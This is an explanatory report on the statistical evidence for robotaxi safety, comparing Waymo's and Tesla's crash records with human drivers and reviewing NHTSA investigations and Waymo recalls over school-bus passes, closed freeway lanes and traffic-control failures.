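Streetsblog objects that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Waymo says nobody has reliable data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate directly. If their injury crash rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be about 64 percent lower than theirs. They would match Waymo only if their rate were less than a fifth of the average.

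An earlier study that Jang discusses, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. The study mixed driverless cars with cars that a person was supervising, so it can't show that Waymo has either weakness. Waymo's public totals aren't broken down by light conditions, and such a breakdown would help settle the question.

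Waymo's crash record includes miles driven on older software, but its cars have driven about four-fifths of their miles since the end of 2024, so the totals mostly describe recent systems. However, an update that made the cars worse last month would barely change the totals.

The results apply only to places like those where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. The published comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five metropolitan areas gets much snow. The record is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a snowy city or on a fast road, where there may be less time to correct an error and a crash is likely to be worse.

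### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison, but they have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other vehicles died. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but a fair comparison has to include such crashes because the figures for human drivers include them too.

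The distance needed follows from the same rule as the number of roadworks trials, and the reasoning behind it is short. If an event happens at random with an average rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is

e^(−rN).

If an event happens at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is e^(−rN), which falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. So if a fleet drives N miles without the event, the event's true rate is probably below 3/N, which statisticians call the 95 percent upper bound.

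In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used this reasoning to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they cause fewer deaths than people do. Americans were then dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the answer was

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

Waymo's total is now almost exactly the 275 million miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than the national rate. But this calculation assumes no deaths. With one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so the right figure for Waymo's streets would be different.

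The table gives the distance for less severe crashes, using Waymo's human benchmarks and the national rate of fatal crashes in 2024.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 800,000 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 273 million |

To learn about fatal crashes without waiting for them, Waymo's researchers reconstructed ones that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, particularly because speeding and drunk driving cause so many deaths and a computer should do neither. But the simulation covers only crashes that people had, so it can't include new kinds that only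 a driverless car would cause.

### Tesla's driverless miles

In July 2026, Tesla reported 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton. Even if nobody had been hurt, the upper bound would be

3 / 380,000 ≈ 7.9 injury crashes per million miles,

about twice the human benchmark on Waymo's streets. A perfect record over that distance couldn't show that the cars were as safe as people.

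Tesla's total has grown quickly since then. The next milestone, reported in early September, was 1 million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). By the end of that month the total was nearly 2 million, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. In one week in October, Tesla's robotaxis drove further than Waymo's in Austin, although *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) notes that Waymo still drove seven times as far nationally. Tesla's newer total of 10 million robotaxi miles can't be used here until the company separates driverless miles from supervised ones.

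The number of crashes has grown too. Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes in NHTSA's records through September: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Tesla's term "notable" must therefore exclude some crashes. The count comes to about 12 crashes per million miles. This is not comparable to the human rate of 4.1, because the companies' reports include crashes that people would never report.

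If 22 percent of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS sample, there were roughly five such crashes. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.8 per million miles, or from 80 percent below the human rate to more than 40 percent above it. The real share may be higher than 22 percent, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in 2025. The figures support neither Motorhead's headline that the robotaxis are less safe than humans nor Tesla's claims.

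Some of the crashes are hard to compare with the human benchmark. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from Dallas in September. The car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour, and one of its two passengers later reported seeking medical care. NHTSA's records list this as an injury with hospitalisation. It may have been a driving error, but few human drivers would report hitting a pothole to the police, so the human benchmark contains hardly any crashes like it.

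A crash count can also mix different kinds of driving. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes involving the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, in its first two months of service. But four of these happened during driverless service, at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that injured someone happened in faster tests with a driver aboard.

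In five other robotaxi crashes, a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. Motorhead reports that in four of them the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own, and that Tesla still recorded its automated system as engaged in all five. These crashes are evidence that the network sometimes needs a human driver even when there isn't one in the car, but they aren't direct evidence that it drives badly, since a person was steering. Motorhead found no crashes during remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

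### Why supervised miles measure two drivers

Tesla has far more data on supervised driving, but these data measure the car and the driver together. If a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its drivers miss one error in 1,000, it will crash once every million miles on average. A system that makes a dangerous error every 100,000 miles will crash just as often if its drivers are inattentive and miss one in ten. Without a human, the first system would crash 100 times as often.

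Supervised crash rates can still show whether people are safer with the system than without it, provided the comparison is fair. Tesla's best-known comparison, its executives' claim that Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than a human driver, was unfair. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* describes a Reuters investigation that found Tesla had compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with all crashes in the United States, including minor ones.

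Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but only about 1.1 in which their own airbags deploy. Tesla's method, which compares airbag crashes with police-reported ones, would make these drivers appear almost four times as safe as they are.

Reuters also pointed out that Tesla compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older. The Swiss Re results imply that people in the newest cars cause roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer claims than drivers in general, so this is a smaller problem. Together, the two corrections could reduce a tenfold advantage to about a twofold one, before any adjustment for roads.

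The mix of roads affects a system's overall crash rate because people use driver assistance heavily on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Motorhead reports that the share of Full Self-Driving miles driven off highways rose from 36 to 42 percent in about a year. If a system had one airbag crash per million miles off highways and 0.2 on highways, that shift alone would raise its overall rate from 0.49 to 0.54, or about 10 percent.

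Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed with driver assistance engaged rose much more than that. Between January and September 2026 there were 414 on ordinary roads, up 186 percent from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160 percent. More driving must explain part of the increase, but outsiders would need the miles driven with each system on each type of road to work out how much. The figures also appear to combine Full Self-Driving with Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system.

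Researchers can't easily examine the individual crashes either. Companies must report a serious crash if driver assistance was on at any time within 30 seconds of the impact, and Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of these reports. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla withholds the description of what happened in 99.9 percent of its reports. Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the car was on a road where the system was meant to operate. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions.

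Tesla withholds some fields of its crash reports, including the description of the crash, as confidential business information. Without those fields, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether a new version fixed an old fault. Journalists have had to match the records with local news by time and place. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the latest cases found this way. A report that a system was engaged doesn't show that it caused the crash, and the missing description would help to decide whether it did. Tesla's large share of reports isn't a sign of danger in itself either, because its customers probably drive more miles with assistance than any other company's.

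Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* reports that Waymo considers gradually improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver a "false summit". Crash records can't confirm this, but they do support the narrower point that a good supervised record is no substitute for driverless miles, because the supervisor may have prevented crashes that the system would have had on its own.

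### Other operators

No other American operator has published enough data for a similar comparison. IIHS judged that 50 crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 involving Zoox were serious enough to report to the police. It could not calculate crash rates without the companies' mileage. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

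Even the crash reports are easy to misread. Waymo lists the driver type as "None" when a car is driverless, while Cruise always listed a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only the "None" reports from 2021 to 2024 would return 455 crashes from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Towing records are misleading too. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did, probably because companies collect any car that can't continue by itself, however slight the damage.

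Chinese operators such as Baidu's Apollo Go don't report their crashes in China to NHTSA, so neither IIHS nor Jang could include them. No one could judge safety from such a company's total miles or rides without matched human crash data from the same streets.

In an older comparison between companies, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used California's records to calculate how often their vehicles crashed in San Francisco, including minor crashes.

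| Driver in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| People driving for Uber | 139 million | 15.5 |
| Waymo, driverless pilot | 995,000 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | 461,000 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless public service | 266,000 | 63.9 |

The study's human and driverless crash rates aren't directly comparable, because people report fewer minor crashes. But Waymo and Cruise both had to report minor crashes, and Cruise's rate was about four times Waymo's, even though both companies used cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps. They may have driven in different districts or at different hours, but the gap is still a reason not to judge a robotaxi by its list of components.

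### What the record can't show about architecture

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its whole system causes fewer injuries than human drivers on the surface streets of five American metropolitan areas. Comparing it with Tesla's record can't show how much of this comes from the hybrid design, because the companies also differ in their sensors, maps and remote help. Any of these differences could explain a higher crash rate for Tesla. Tesla's service is also often limited to outlying parts of cities, according to The Standard. Traffic there may be easier, so Tesla's crash rate could match Waymo's even if its system drove less safely.

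A proper test would change only the architecture. A company could give half its fleet an end-to-end system and the other half a hybrid one, with the same sensors and maps, then assign rides to them at random. The main obstacle is that injury crashes are now rare. If one version had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, as Waymo's cars do, and the other had half as many, each version would have to drive about 73 million miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Waymo's fleet drove around 50 million miles between April and June 2026, so the trial would take the whole fleet about nine months, during which neither version could change.

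Smaller differences would take far longer to detect, and running the trial would be unethical if one version already looked more dangerous in simulation. Counting near misses or hard braking would give an answer sooner, but the company would first have to show that these predict injuries equally well for both designs. For example, a hybrid car that brakes hard whenever its validation layer rejects a path might have more sudden stops but fewer injuries.

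## Driving errors that regulators have investigated

A car can repeatedly drive illegally around children or road workers without hitting anyone, and an injury-crash rate does not count these errors. Regulators' filings describe some of them. The best-documented cases involve Waymo, whose hybrid system includes explicit checks, so they show how that design can fail too.

### Passing stopped school buses

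State laws generally require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened NHTSA's investigation on 17 October, reports that the car approached from a side street, steered around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and then drove past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

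The school district in Austin counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo vehicles. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, according to an email to the company from Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more passes.

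On 10 December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no known problem around stopped school buses until a software release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new software, the system could wrongly treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could move off.

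In these cases, the car had detected the bus and begun to yield. It erred because it made a faulty prediction and prioritized getting out of the way over staying put. The filing doesn't state whether engineers wrote that priority or the system learned it. It also doesn't mention the validation layer, so outsiders can't tell whether that layer had a rule about school buses.

The case supports Elluswamy's argument about the puddle and the oncoming lane, because two sensible aims conflicted and the system ranked them wrongly. It also gives less reason to expect that engineers can change one part of a hybrid system without disturbing the rest. But Waymo's engineers traced the fault within weeks and could explain it in a paragraph, which would probably be harder with a pure end-to-end network. A firm rule against moving while the bus's red lights were flashing would have prevented these passes,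 if the car detected the lights.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Most miles don't include a stopped school bus, so the share of stopped buses that the cars passed would be more informative than this rate, but the filing doesn't give it.

### After the school-bus fix

Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin district nevertheless reported five more incidents in November. Some of those cars may not have had the update, but the incidents continued into January.

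On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin waited at a stopped school bus until a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals, and then drove past. The fault in the recall doesn't explain this pass, and the NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo did. This one incident slightly supports Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

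Waymo could bar remote agents from sending a car past a bus while the car's cameras detect flashing red lights. But a car that mistook reflections for flashing lights could then be stuck beside a parked bus, and remote assistance exists partly to resolve such mistakes.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the total is confidential. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March.

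The fix may have helped a good deal even if most incidents came after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in the 50 weeks after it. Then 60 percent came afterwards, but the weekly rate fell by 73 percent, from 2.2 to 0.6. School holidays would make the real improvement smaller, while growth in the fleet would make it larger. A 73 percent reduction might still be inadequate for a defect that endangers children. Without the real counts, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can calculate the actual reduction.

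### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also kept driving into closed freeway lanes after several attempts to fix the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe the autumn ones.

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What Waymo did next |
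|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted it again, then installed new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped driving on freeways |

In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into planned roadworks. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. The filing doesn't break the incidents down by cause or describe the other hazards.

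These two causes call for different remedies. If the car doesn't recognise the zone, a rule against entering closed lanes can't help, but advance information about closures might. If it recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid something else, a firm rule would keep it out, but could also stop it from avoiding a real danger.

The June remedy combined several approaches that developers disagree about. The new software recognised construction zones better and prioritised them over other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

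By October the cars were entering closed lanes again. Because Waymo had made all these changes together, we can't tell from the later incidents which changes helped, or how many more incidents there would have been without them. Wilkins quotes an official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both recognition and the decision that follows.

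California's regulator intervened after two incidents in the Bay Area. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In the other incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic with their vehicles, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. A simple rule against overtaking on the shoulder might have stopped the car. To determine why the patrol cars were moving slowly, it would have needed more context, perhaps from a vision-language model.

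California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

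Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. The cars are staying off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy. This restriction is the easiest of Waymo's responses to verify, because a car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane.

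Many of the incidents shared a date with others, including five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars in a fleet share software, so if one mishandles a road layout, the next is likely to mishandle it too. The 24 incidents may therefore represent far fewer than 24 different situations. Engineers need to test a repair on many different closures, because they would learn little more from sending many cars past the same cones than from sending one.

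### Why the crash rate barely changes

Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes, so these errors are compatible with its record of 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Errors such as illegally passing a school bus can be dangerous without noticeably changing crash statistics. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, the 25 passes that schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded would cause 0.025 injuries on average. No one could detect that difference in Waymo's record, which already contains about 183 injury crashes. These errors also mainly endanger road crews and children getting off buses, and a citywide average doesn't show whether the risk to these groups has grown.

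### A hidden officer, a flooded lane and a child

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, covering how its cars respond when someone directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. According to Rivers, the recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

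In that case the car had apparently interpreted the gesture correctly, so a better language model might not have helped. The car needed to keep the instruction in memory. Engineers could write a rule that an order to stop remains in force until the officer changes it, or train a network on scenes in which the officer disappears from view. Waymo finished installing its own fix on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

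Waymo's May 2026 recall covered cars that, on faster roads, could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A better estimate of uncertainty would have helped little unless it also made the car stop or turn away. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

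Regulators are also investigating a collision in which it isn't yet clear whether the car made an error. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby.

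Mobileye's argument for an explicit speed limit beside parked vehicles applies directly here. No camera on the car could detect a child completely hidden behind an SUV, but the time of day and the people nearby were reasons for caution, and such a limit could account for both. The investigation may show whether the car should have been going more slowly.

### Tesla's red lights and school zones

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that ran red lights or drove the wrong way while a person supervised Full Self-Driving. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect in the system. The number of violations excludes errors that the supervising driver caught.

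An explicit check looks more useful for red lights than for most driving decisions, because the law is clear and there is seldom a good reason to break it. Elluswamy's talks describe no separate layer that could stop a Tesla from running a red light. The check would still have to work out which lane each light controls. For wrong-way driving, a map that records each lane's direction would give the check information that doesn't depend on the cameras.

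Before choosing a repair, engineers would have to find out whether the network detected the red light. If it didn't, they would need to improve its perception, perhaps by training it on more examples of signals in glare. If it detected the light but the car drove on, a rule applied to the network's output would be a more direct remedy. Tesla can query its network for the state of traffic lights, which should help distinguish the two cases.

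The second Tesla case is only an allegation so far. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition received on 23 September 2026, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, exceed posted limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the request for an investigation. Its notice lists no crashes or injuries.

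If the allegation is true, the network may have learned to speed from human drivers, failed to detect a sign, or failed to recognise that the zone was active. School-zone limits often apply only at certain hours or while a light flashes, so the car needs more context than for an ordinary limit. Once it has the correct limit, a maximum speed is one of the easiest rules to enforce.

Waymo's longer list of recalls doesn't show that its cars make more errors per mile. NHTSA estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, compared with 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's November recalls, and Waymo has driven much further without a human. Some errors are also easier to document than others. The school bus in the January case had cameras that record passing vehicles, but most junctions and school zones have nothing similar.

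### How to tell whether a repair worked

Waymo's recall filings describe what the new software does but give few details of how the company tested it. The school-bus filing mentions only "successful validation" before release. Testimony to the Oregon Legislature quotes a trade-press account of another test, in which a school official provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. This was a good way to check whether the cars recognised different buses, but the fault in the recall arose after a car had recognised the bus, so testers would also have to put the car where it might seem to be blocking the bus.

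Replaying the recorded passes in simulation could show whether the new software handles known cases, but not how often the cars will fail in new ones. As in the earlier roadworks example, showing that they pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000 would take about 3,000 varied encounters in which no car passes the bus. The company identified the first known case of the fault, on 22 September 2025, by monitoring its fleet, without a citation. It could therefore probably count both the stopped buses its cars meet and the ones they pass, and publish the figures.

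Engineers also have to check that later updates don't undo the repair. The release that caused the school-bus fault had passed whatever tests Waymo required at the time. Adding every investigated error to those tests would help, but the tests would also need to vary each scene so that the software doesn't learn only the recorded version.

California will have to decide how much evidence it needs before it lifts its ban. The eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November occurred about every 4.6 days. If they had been independent and Waymo had kept driving the same distance on freeways each day, it would have needed about 14 days without an incident to show that the rate had fallen at all, and about 139 to show that it had fallen tenfold. Because the incidents tend to come in groups, the real periods would be longer. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)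 reports that the state restricted Waymo's permits for public service and for driverless testing. Waymo therefore still appears able to collect the evidence with safety drivers, as long as it counts each time a driver had to steer the car away from a closed lane.
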